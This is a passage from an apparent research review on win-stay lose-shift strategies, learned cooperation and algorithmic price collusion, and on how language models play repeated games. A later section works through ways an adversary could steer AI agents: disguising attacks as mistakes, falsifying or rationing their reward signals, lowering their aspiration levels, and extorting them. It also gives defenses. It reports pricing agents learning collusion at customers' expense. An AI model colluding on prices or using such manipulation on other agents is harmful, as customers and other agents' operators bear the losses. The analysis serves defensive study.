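where b_A and b_B are the benefits in the good and degraded environments. The WSLS condition, δ > c/(b − c), has the same form. In both cases a defector saves c now and pays for it one round later. With WSLS, the partner imposes the loss by defecting, and here the environment does it.

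In 100 simulated runs with a discount factor of 0.999, Q-learners that started as defectors consistently learned to cooperate in both conditions. Under the same learning settings, players in an ordinary repeated game with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1 moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. So where the environment reacts to defection, learners may cooperate without developing a rule for responding to each other. An agent trained this way could be easy to exploit if it were later moved to an environment that doesn't react.

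Group size limits this effect. Geng and colleagues used a public goods game in which the pool multiplier was 2.8 in the good environment and 1.2 in the degraded one. The environment degraded with a probability equal to the share of members who defected, and it recovered only if everyone cooperated. Unconditional cooperation is stable if the group has fewer than 2.8 + 1.6δ members, so four at most. In simulations, it emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

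Their results also support Barfuss and Meylahn's point about luck. Random fluctuations in learning shrink with the square root of the batch size. In a game where both mutual cooperation and mutual defection were stable, agents that learned from smaller batches escaped mutual defection sooner.

### Why economists call it collusion

If the two players are competing sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other seller. Economists call this kind of cooperation collusion, and it comes at the customers' expense. Meylahn and Schäfer note that collusion between pricing algorithms is most likely legal under current antitrust law.

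The best-known study is by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that two Q-learning agents in a simulated market settled on prices well above the competitive level. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the last round, which gave it 225 states instead of four. The discount factor was 0.95, and exploration gradually fell to zero.

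Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to undercut the other for a single round. The other agent cut its price too, and both prices later returned to their earlier level. This resembles the way two WSLS players respond to a mistaken defection, and the researchers interpreted it as a learned system of reward and punishment. The interpretation matters to regulators because high prices look more like a cartel's when sellers defend them by retaliating than when they result from incomplete learning.

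Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market. Prices were again high, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In 98% of pairs, prices also recovered after a forced undercut, within five rounds on average. The researchers then froze the agents' strategies and tested whether retaliation deterred undercutting.

- **A price increase** provoked the same reaction. When they forced one agent to charge the monopoly price, the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. A WSLS player also defects after any mismatch, whichever player was the more cooperative, so this finding alone doesn't exclude a similar rule.
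- **Undercutting** often paid. A one-round undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible response to the partner's frozen strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one agent could have gained by changing its strategy.
- **New partners** could not coordinate. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, the rise in prices above the competitive level shrank by 80%.

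The last result shows that, unlike WSLS players, the pricing agents had learned something that worked only with the partner they had trained with. Two WSLS players who have never met can cooperate and repair a mistake because each follows the whole rule. Calvano and colleagues had also tried new pairings, but let the agents keep learning. The agents' extra profits dropped from 85% to about 20% of the possible gain, then partly recovered.

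Prices can therefore stay high even when undercutting would be profitable, if agents stop exploring before they discover that. This stability is weaker than that of WSLS in the prisoner's dilemma, where no other strategy would be better for a patient partner.

How quickly pricing programs reach high prices also matters. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that neural-network learners reached collusive strategies faster than Q-learners did in some runs.

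There is also some evidence from real markets. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German gas stations, in which adopting pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where several competitors used them. This fits with algorithms learning to avoid competition, but we can't tell from margins alone what rule they follow.

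## Do language models follow such rules?

The Q-learners that reached WSLS learned it over many rounds of reward and correction. A language model's parameters, by contrast, usually stay fixed during the game, and its only information about earlier rounds is the text of the prompt. Any rule it follows therefore comes from its earlier training and from the way the prompt describes the game. This allows a simple test in which researchers describe a past round to the model and ask for its next move.

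### Asking models for a whole strategy

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, ran this test on five models from 2024 and 2025. Their prompt described a repeated game with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They labeled the two moves L and R and never mentioned cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma. They asked each model for its opening move and for its move after each of the four outcomes, 50 times each. By presenting every outcome to every model, they avoided the usual problem of inferring a strategy from games in which nobody defects.

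The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

| Model | Opening move | After R | After S | After T | After P | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | WSLS with some randomness |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | Close to 50 | Between WSLS and Forgiver |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
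| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

None of the models played WSLS exactly. Gemini kept exploiting a cooperator, as a WSLS player would, but cooperated after mutual defection less than half the time. GPT-5 cooperated after mutual defection, but about half the time it stopped exploiting a cooperator, as a Forgiver player would. Forgiver is a strategy that defects only after being exploited.

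Four of the five models cooperated at least sometimes after mutual defection, which people in laboratory games seldom do. However, Pal and colleagues chose settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable. Fifty answers to one prompt therefore show how close the model is to a tie between cooperating and defecting on that prompt, but give little evidence of how it would answer a differently worded one.

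In an endless game, all five strategies are equilibria. When games last 100 rounds on average, only those of GPT-4o and Llama remain equilibria. WSLS isn't an equilibrium at these payoffs in any discounted game.

Pal and colleagues also asked the models for a move after every possible pair of rounds. With this longer history, GPT-5 became willing to cooperate after being exploited if it had exploited the other player in the round before. This resembles contrite tit-for-tat, in which a player accepts retaliation for its own defection. Claude became less forgiving, defecting even after a round of mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that.

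### How the prompt changes the rule

Pal and colleagues first told the models only that the game would last several rounds. When they added the probability that the game would end after each round, some models changed strategy. Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger at every probability from 1% to 50%. GPT-4o switched from grim trigger to a strategy between grim trigger and WSLS. Claude played Forgiver throughout, even when the game had a 50% chance of ending after each round.

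Gemini and GPT-5 behaved more as theory predicts, cooperating less as the expected game got shorter. Gemini cooperated less on its opening move and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting the other player and after mutual defection.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found a similar insensitivity in six models from 2024 and early 2025. They copied an experiment in which people had played the prisoner's dilemma with different chances of another round:

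| Chance of another round | Cooperation by people | Cooperation by models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 33% |
| 50% | 27% | 38% |
| 75% | 38% | 38% |

The models seemed to respond more to the mention of a possible future than to its likelihood. Individual models differed widely from the averages, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always cooperated in these games, while DeepSeek-R1 almost never did.

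The models responded more sensibly to changes in payoffs. In another set of experiments by Pal and colleagues, a player who cooperated gave up x points and the other player received 10. In a very long game, WSLS is an equilibrium only if x is below 5. Gemini and GPT-4o both played WSLS when x was small and grim trigger when it was large, although Gemini's version of grim trigger did not reliably open with cooperation. This is probably the best evidence that some models can play WSLS when the game suits it. GPT-5 went from Forgiver to almost always defecting as x rose. Claude played Forgiver until x reached 10, where mutual cooperation leaves players no better off than mutual defection.

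Adding one sentence of instruction often had a larger effect than changing the game:

| Added instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Exploit the other agent as much as possible | All five always or almost always defected |
| Maximize your own number of points | Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected, Llama played grim trigger, and GPT-5 played a noisy WSLS |
| Think about fair outcomes | All five played something like Forgiver |
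| Be a saint | Four always cooperated, and Llama played Forgiver |
| Play like a pro | Claude switched to WSLS and Llama to grim trigger, and the others changed little |

The second instruction matters most in practice because a company might well tell its agent to get as much as it can. That instruction removed nearly all cooperation in three of the five models.

Even changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning can affect how often a model cooperates. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told GPT-5.2 (2025) that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximize its payoff. They presented this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran 30 ten-round games with each. The cooperation rate differed by 76 percentage points between two of these formats. The same change of format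 moved another model's rate by only 1 point. A strategy measured with a single prompt may therefore depend on that prompt as much as on the model, and researchers can't tell without trying other prompts.

### Why another study found more WSLS

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, reported frequent WSLS in models from 2024. They had the models play ten-round games and labelled each player's sequence of moves by strategy, using a neural network trained on simulated players that followed one of four strategies and sometimes made mistakes. WSLS accounted for 46.5% of the labels for Llama 3.1 405B, 34.1% for GPT-4o, 29.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24.3% for Mistral Large.

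The result for GPT-4o doesn't necessarily contradict Pal and colleagues' finding that the model played grim trigger. The classifier included only WSLS, tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect, so a grim trigger player would have received one of those labels or been excluded from the analysis.

The labels also overlap. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit WSLS, tit-for-tat and always cooperate equally well, and Huynh and colleagues counted such a game under every label that fitted. A model whose games were all mutual cooperation would therefore score 33% for each of the three. GPT-4o's scores are not far from that, with 34.1% for WSLS, 26.4% for always cooperate and about 29% for tit-for-tat. The researchers kept only games that the network had classified with more than 90% confidence, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the network classified games using four labels that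 can describe the same moves.

The prompts differed too. Huynh and colleagues gave their players cooperative or selfish personalities and showed them the whole history of the game. Much smaller changes than these shifted GPT-4o's strategy between grim trigger and WSLS, so both studies' findings could be correct for their own settings.

Overlap between labels can't fully explain Llama's 46.5%, since a share above one third requires some games that fitted WSLS and at most one other label. This would be the most interesting figure in the study if the paper's conclusion didn't instead describe Llama as often defecting unconditionally. The researchers also coded Option A as defection, although it is the cooperative move if the payoffs are rewards. Their coding makes sense only if the payoffs are penalties, which is how they describe them in the results.

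Pal and colleagues' method gives much better evidence about which rule a model would follow after a given round, but its weakness is that the round never took place. When they had the five models play one another for at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When the prompt said the game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 changed its behavior, defecting in the last round. Since no model defected before the last round, these games don't show how the models would respond to a defection.

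### Would the models repair a mistake?

The answers to the single-round questions allow a rough prediction. Suppose that two copies of a model play each other, that each responds only to the last round with the frequencies in the first table, and that 1% of moves flip by accident. If GPT-5 always cooperates after mutual defection, the long-run cooperation rates are:

| Strategy of both players | Long-run cooperation |
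|---|---|
| WSLS | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% |

Claude's result is surprisingly low for such a forgiving strategy. Suppose Alice and Bob both play Forgiver and Alice defects by mistake. She cooperates in the next round while Bob retaliates, then he cooperates while she retaliates, and they keep alternating like two tit-for-tat players. Two Forgiver players still do better than two tit-for-tat players, who cooperate 50% of the time, because one more mistake by either player ends the alternation.

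Gemini is slow to recover from mutual defection, as is any version of WSLS that only sometimes cooperates after it. Each player cooperates after mutual defection only 42% of the time, so the pair takes about 8.5 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation.

Forgiver did very well in tournaments that Pal and colleagues calculated from the models' answers. Claude's strategies won 12 of 15 tournaments that included games between copies. But almost all the strategies started by cooperating and kept cooperating, and the tournaments had no added errors, so they didn't test this weakness.

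The prediction also assumes that a model ignores everything before the last round, but a real agent usually sees more. Pal and colleagues' review of earlier work includes two more direct tests. Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 (2023) normally refused to cooperate again after one defection, but became willing to when told that the other player could make mistakes. Richard Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 2024) write strategies in words, which they then turned into programs. When they added noise to the games, Claude's strategies led to more mutual defection and lower payoffs, although some prompts reduced these effects.

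More recent models don't look like WSLS players in actual games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared 25 models and measured how often each cooperated after the other player had cooperated or defected:

| Model | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 83.6% | 0.3% |
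| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano (2025) | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These figures combine ten cooperation games and aren't broken down by the model's own last move, so they can't fully distinguish between strategies, but they are hard to reconcile with WSLS. A WSLS player facing an unconditional defector alternates between cooperating and defecting, so it cooperates after half of the other's defections. The opponents included unconditional defectors, yet each of the first four models cooperated after less than 5% of defections.

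Claude Sonnet 4's Forgiver strategy would also alternate against a defector. Either Anthropic's later models are less forgiving, or a real record of repeated defection affects a model differently from a description of one bad round. Claude 3 Haiku (2024), an older model, was forgiving in actual play. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments that mixed language models with fixed strategies, including WSLS and a random player. Haiku was the most likely of their language models to restore cooperation, both after being exploited and after exploiting another player.

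The studies conflict most clearly on Llama 3.3 70B. Pal and colleagues found that it always cooperated after mutual cooperation and nearly always after defecting against a cooperator. In the 25-model comparison, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after the other player cooperated. The studies used different games, opponents and prompts, any of which might explain the gap.

A model's successor may also behave quite differently. The overall cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini (2024) to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash among Google's Flash models. The newest models in the comparison date from early 2026, and the most advanced ones were tested only once in each setting. The results are therefore weak evidence about models released later that year.

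### How a model gets stuck in mutual defection

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines what goes wrong inside a game. The study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (2025), a fairly small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed strategies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance of another round.

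The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions: which strategy the opponent was using, and which move the model would make. They used the probabilities the model assigned to the answers to track its identification of the opponent and its choice of move through the reasoning.

The model did badly against tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player never defects first, so every spell of mutual defection began with a defection by the model. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly identified its opponent as an unconditional defector. The average probability it assigned to the opponent playing tit-for-tat fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its own probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%.

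Reasoning made the model less likely to cooperate against tit-for-tat, where cooperation is the best move. The probability it gave to cooperating fell from 71% before any reasoning to 35% by the end. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying the strategy, it had favored the right one at some earlier point. Against the other strategies, reasoning made the best move more likely.

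The wrong identification was sometimes reasonable. As Tirapongprasert and colleagues point out, a tit-for-tat player and an unconditional defector have identical visible records after ten rounds of mutual defection. But the model could have resolved this ambiguity by cooperating once. With a 70% chance of another round, the model loses 1 point by trying cooperation if the opponent always defects. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat and the model keeps cooperating, the model gains about 3.7 points. Cooperation is therefore worth trying if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 21%, and the model's average estimate of that chance was well above 21% even late in the game.

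A WSLS player tries cooperating after every mutual defection, without working out what kind of opponent it faces. But against tit-for-tat, it returns to defection just as the other player starts to cooperate. An agent that reasons about its opponent could do better here, but only if it tests its conclusion.

The written reasoning may also leave things out. In one round against tit-for-tat, the model's internal activations pointed to words like "exploit" about 600 tokens before the text mentioned exploitation. This result comes from one round with one small model, so larger models might well behave differently.

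### Longer records and further training

A WSLS player uses only the last round, while a language model can use as many past rounds as fit in its prompt. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the length of this record affects cooperation. They had copies of seven open models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. Longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

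In the prisoner's dilemma, however, only two of the seven models cooperated less with more past rounds visible. GPT-OSS-20B (2025) fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with 80, and Mistral-7B (2023) fell from 97% to 85%. The other five cooperated in nearly every round once at least one past round was visible. Their high cooperation rates don't show that they can restore cooperation after a mistake, since two unconditional cooperators would produce the same record.

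The content of the record mattered more than its length. In a game about trust, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested. This fits the behavior of the model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied, which got stuck because old defections remained in its record and made new ones more likely. It also suggests that showing an agent less of its history could help. In games between copies with different record lengths, the copy shown two rounds usually cooperated more than the copy shown 80.

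Written reasoning often increased the harm. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly but in only 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first. The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, after which it cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma at all record lengths tested. But 98% of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate, which would leave it open to exploitation.

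In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked where the sensitivity to long records comes from. They compared three versions of each of seven small open models released between 2023 and 2025: a base version trained only to predict text, a second also trained on examples of good answers, and a third trained further using preferences or rewards. Copies played for 200 rounds with access to either the last two rounds or the last forty.

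Averaged over six games, the longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points in the second versions and 11 points in the third. Most of the growth in this effect therefore came from training on examples of good answers, which is perhaps surprising for training meant to make models helpful.

The base models are an odd standard of comparison, though. In the study's three-player prisoner's dilemma, with forty visible rounds, they cooperated 53% to 54% of the time whatever the payoffs were, which is close to the rate random choice would produce. The trained versions cooperated only 9% to 16% of the time, but this may be partly because they responded more to earlier rounds. *COOPSHIFT* suggests a feedback loop in which a model that responds to defection by defecting adds another defection to the record its partner responds to. The overall cooperation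 rates don't show whether this happened, because they don't separate how a model responds to defection from how readily it resumes cooperation.

### Do models react to winning and losing?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model can play WSLS by comparing the two players' moves, without treating any payoff as a win or a loss. Rock-paper-scissors makes it a little easier to tell whether a model is comparing moves or responding to outcomes, because it has clear wins and losses and three possible moves. People playing it often repeat a winning move and change a losing one, although some do the opposite.

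Zheng and colleagues had six models play 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against one another. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 in versions from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025. In half of 126 sequences of play, a model's next move depended detectably on whether it had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of 36 of 90 people.

After a loss, the models usually switched to the move that would have beaten their opponent's last move. For example, a model that lost with rock against paper usually chose scissors next. GPT-4o and o1 did this after more than 70% of their losses. Choosing this best reply requires knowing the opponent's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to either move is to defect, so this habit would not produce WSLS there.

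The two Claude models often didn't stay after a win, either. After winning with rock against scissors, they tended to choose scissors. This works well against an opponent that reacts to losses as the other models did, because that opponent would choose paper next.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how well the models adapted to two programs with fixed habits. Each program followed its habit 80% of the time after a win or a loss and otherwise chose one of the other moves. The table shows the average difference in wins over 50 rounds.

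| Program's habit | People's lead | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a winning move and, after a loss, plays the move that beats its last one | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| After a win, plays the move its last one would beat, and repeats a losing move | 6.4 | −6.4 |

After a loss, the models usually play the move that beats the program's last move, which explains both results. If the program has just beaten rock with paper, the model usually plays scissors next. Scissors beats the first program, which usually repeats paper, but loses to the second, which usually switches to rock. If the model then plays paper to beat rock, the second program switches to scissors and wins again, and this can continue as long as neither changes its pattern.

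People adapted to the second program by repeating their winning moves much more often, which worked because the program tended to repeat its losing moves. The models hardly changed their reactions. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, finished an average of 20 wins behind, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished slightly ahead.

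## Can an adversary steer an agent by making it lose?

Some language models lost badly at rock-paper-scissors because they reacted predictably to losses. An adversary that knows how an agent reacts to losing could inflict losses to steer it. The adversary's influence depends on whether the agent follows a fixed rule, adapts its aspiration level or learns a new strategy.

### Controlling a WSLS agent

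A WSLS agent repeats its move when the opponent cooperates and changes it when the opponent defects. If it opens with cooperation and makes no mistakes, it cooperates whenever the opponent has defected an even number of times in earlier rounds. The opponent can therefore choose the agent's next move, but doing so also affects both players' payoffs in the current round.

An adversary can't give the agent 0 twice in a row, because the agent defects after each 0 and gets at least 1. The adversary does the most harm in the long run by defecting every round, which holds the agent to an average of 0.5. The agent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting.

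The adversary averages 2.5 a round this way instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating, so it gives up 0.5 a round to reduce the agent's payoff by 2.5. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it averages 3 either way, so the attack doesn't reduce its own payoff. These figures are an illustration calculated from the rule, not experimental results.

The adversary can also disguise the attack as a mistake. Suppose it defects during mutual cooperation, defects again in the next round and then cooperates. A WSLS partner that had defected by mistake would make the same moves. In each of these episodes, the agent loses 5 points and the adversary loses 1. If the adversary starts an episode in 5% of cooperative rounds, the agent can't distinguish it from an honest WSLS partner with a 5% error rate.

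Language models don't follow WSLS this exactly, but early losses can still push them toward defection. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) compares WSLS with the choices of Mixtral, an open model from 2023. If the opponent defected early, Mixtral tended to defect more for the rest of the game. A slight increase in the randomness of its output could also move its probability of defecting from 10% to 90%.

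One defense is to give the agent a loss budget. The agent follows WSLS but keeps a score, which starts at 0 and changes each round by the agent's payoff minus 1. If the score reaches −5, the agent defects from then on. A constant defector would bring it there in nine rounds. Since defecting always yields at least 1, the agent can never fall more than 5 points behind the total that constant defection would have guaranteed.

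The score should never rise above 0. Otherwise an adversary could cooperate for 50 rounds to build up credit and then exploit the agent for more than 200. Even with this cap, the adversary can repeatedly defect twice and cooperate once without ever exhausting the budget. The agent then averages 1.33 and the adversary 2.67. The budget guarantees a minimum payoff, but one far below the payoff for cooperation.

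### Lowering an agent's standards

An agent whose aspiration level follows its payoffs can stop counting low payoffs as losses. Suppose it switches moves after every loss, starts with an aspiration level of 2 and moves that level a tenth of the way toward each payoff (h = 0.1). The table gives a worked example of its play against a constant defector.

| Round | Agent's move | Payoff | Aspiration level after the round |
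|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | 0 | 1.80 |
| 2 | Defects | 1 | 1.72 |
| 3 | Cooperates | 0 | 1.55 |
| … | | | |
| 9 | Cooperates | 0 | 1.04 |
| 10 | Defects | 1 | 1.04 |
| 11 | Cooperates | 0 | 0.94 |
| 12 | Defects | 1 | 0.94 |

After eleven rounds, the aspiration level is below 1, so mutual defection counts as a win and the agent stops trying to restore cooperation. An agent used to getting 3 would take 15 rounds to reach this point, and one that starts at 2 but adapts ten times more slowly would take 109.

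Against this opponent, the lower aspiration level helps the agent, because it then gets 1 every round instead of averaging 0.5. The harm comes later, when the agent meets others. A single WSLS partner with a fixed aspiration level of 2 can repair the damage. The agent defects on this partner and gets 4, which raises its aspiration level to 1.25. The partner then defects too, both count mutual defection as a loss, and they cooperate in the third round.

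But if the adversary has done this to two agents that then meet, both defect and both are satisfied. They keep defecting until one makes a mistake, which takes about 50 rounds at a 1% error rate. Each agent loses about 100 points in that time. The adversary gave up only 4 points per agent, since it averaged 2.64 points per round over the eleven-round attack.

A designer could prevent this by putting a floor under the aspiration level, say at 1.5, so that mutual defection always counts as a loss. But a constant defector could then exploit the agent forever, as it can any WSLS player, so the agent would also need a loss budget. An agent that can tell its partners apart could instead keep a separate aspiration level for each, so that one hostile partner wouldn't affect how it treats the rest.

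Raising an agent's aspiration level is a much weaker attack. After one defection, the adversary would have to let the agent exploit it for eight rounds to raise that level above 3. The adversary would lose 23 points by doing this, and even then the agent would be cooperating with a WSLS partner by the third round.

### Falsified and rationed rewards

An adversary may not need to play the game if it can change the payoffs an agent sees. Suppose Alice and Bob both play WSLS and are cooperating when the adversary shows Alice a payoff of 0 instead of 3. She defects on Bob, and the usual WSLS repair follows. The adversary can keep this cycle going by falsifying one in three of Alice's payoffs. Alice then averages 2.67 and Bob 1.33.

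The adversary can do more damage by also hiding losses. Once Alice is defecting, the adversary shows her a payoff of 3 after every mutual defection, so she never switches back. Bob alternates between cooperating and defecting, as he would against any constant defector. Alice averages 2.5 and Bob 0.5, so the attack hurts Bob more, even though the adversary never altered the payoffs he saw.

If Alice can see Bob's moves, she knows that a reported payoff of 0 is false when Bob cooperated, so she can ignore it and work out the real payoff from the moves. This defense fails if the adversary also controls what she sees of Bob's moves. Both the attack and the defense are worked examples.

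Experiments show that an adversary can steer people's choices by deciding when to give rewards, without lying about them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people choose, then trained an adversary against that network. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options. The adversary had to assign rewards to both options equally often, but could choose the rounds. People chose the adversary's target option about 70% of the time, partly because it placed the other option's rewards in rounds when people were unlikely to choose that option.

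Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a memory-one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix the other player's long-run average payoff anywhere between P and R, whatever the other does. In the running example, a player can hold its opponent to exactly 2 by cooperating with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.6 after being exploited, 0.4 after exploiting the opponent and 0.2 after mutual defection. An unconditional defector and an unconditional cooperator would both average 2 against this player.

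Press and Dyson suggest using this control for training. The player could raise the opponent's average payoff when the opponent's last thousand moves show some chosen pattern and lower it when they don't. An opponent that learned from its payoffs would then learn to produce the pattern, even if the pattern had no value in the game itself.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson's best-known result is about extortion strategies, which tie the two players' payoffs together. The extortioner's surplus above P is always χ times the opponent's:

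extortioner's payoff − P = χ × (opponent's payoff − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. The extortioner enforces this relation with its four probabilities of cooperating. In the running example, one strategy with χ = 3 has the probabilities 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, in the same order as before. The long-run payoffs are:

| Opponent's behavior | Extortioner's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
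|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Always cooperates | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The opponent always gains by cooperating more, but the extortioner gains three times as much. An opponent that only tries to raise its own payoff will therefore end up cooperating unconditionally. In Press and Dyson's simulations with χ = 5, a learner that improved its strategy in small steps always ended at full cooperation.

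*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) proves it for discounted games in which T + S exceeds 2P and the discount factor exceeds both (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). Both fractions equal 1/3 in the running example. The theorem assumes that the opponent knows its exact expected payoff and that the extortioner never changes its strategy.

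An extortioner that demands too much leaves its opponent little reason to cooperate. In the running example, an opponent that always cooperates gets 1 + 8/(1 + 3χ). With χ = 10, that is only 1.26, barely more than it would get from mutual defection. An opponent that understands this can refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer, although refusing hurts both players. But as Press and Dyson point out, refusing is pointless if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and won't revise it in response.

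Extortioners also do badly against each other, because each holds the other to P. In simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013, *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*), evolution didn't favor extortion within a population of more than about ten players. Extortion succeeded between two separate populations that adapted at different speeds. The slower population learned to extort the faster one and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. If the same holds for AI agents, a company that constantly retrains its agent on recent payoffs could be at a disadvantage against one that rarely changes its agent's strategy.

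### Opponents that don't give in

A fixed WSLS agent can't learn to cooperate unconditionally, so extortion gains little from it. Against the extortion strategy with χ = 3, the WSLS player averages 1.31 and the extortioner 1.92. The extortioner would earn more by always cooperating (3) or even always defecting (2.5).

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, call a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner facing it earns less the more it demands. They count WSLS among these strategies, but this doesn't quite hold in the running example. There the extortioner's payoff against WSLS is

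1 + 8χ/(7χ + 5),

which rises with χ, from about 1.67 when χ is just above 1 to 2.14 when χ is very large. An extortioner that adjusted its demands in small steps would therefore get greedier. It would get 3 only if it became exactly fair (χ = 1), both players started by cooperating and neither made mistakes.

Other unbending strategies give a steadier incentive. Suppose the target always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and otherwise cooperates with probability 0.5 after being exploited, 0.7 after exploiting the other player and 0.2 after mutual defection. This player accepts a larger share of any shortfall below R. By Chen and Fu's formulas, the payoffs are:

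| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

An extortioner that wants a high payoff now does best by becoming fair. But an adversary that only wants to do harm can hold this target to 0.71 by always defecting, again below the guaranteed 1. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that PSO Gambler, a strategy optimized by machine learning, is also unbending. In the paper's model, where players interact with their neighbors, unbending players made cooperation much more resilient to extortion.

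An agent could also try to recognize an extortioner from its moves. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) use the record of play to estimate how likely a player is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, then measure how far these probabilities are from the nearest extortion strategy. In the running example, an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, and its probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation is the sum of its probabilities after the two one-sided outcomes (0.8 = 0.5 + 0.3).

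Estimating these probabilities takes a lot of data. In an example from Knight and colleagues, a player that cooperated with probability one half after being exploited had done so in only one of five chances after 20 rounds. Their tests used matches of 2,000 rounds, each repeated 60 times. An agent in a short game would often accuse the wrong partner.

Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament with 204 strategies. The three extortion strategies won more than 85% of their matches but placed 200th to 202nd by total score, because they spent about two-thirds of their rounds in mutual defection. WSLS came 88th. The highest-scoring strategies, many of them trained to maximize their score, cooperated with strong opponents and extorted weak ones, so extortion can raise a player's total score when it is used selectively.

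People cooperated about half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, so they resist extortion to some extent. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on five small open language models, using two extortionate and two generous programs in games of 30 rounds. The models trained mainly to follow instructions tended not to retaliate, which left them open to exploitation. The models trained to reason step by step tended to pursue short-term gains, which undermined cooperation.

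Reminding models to maximize their total payoff over all rounds made several of the reasoning models more willing to reciprocate. But this may not protect them, because giving in maximizes a player's payoff against an extortioner whose strategy is fixed.

### Shaping an opponent that is still learning

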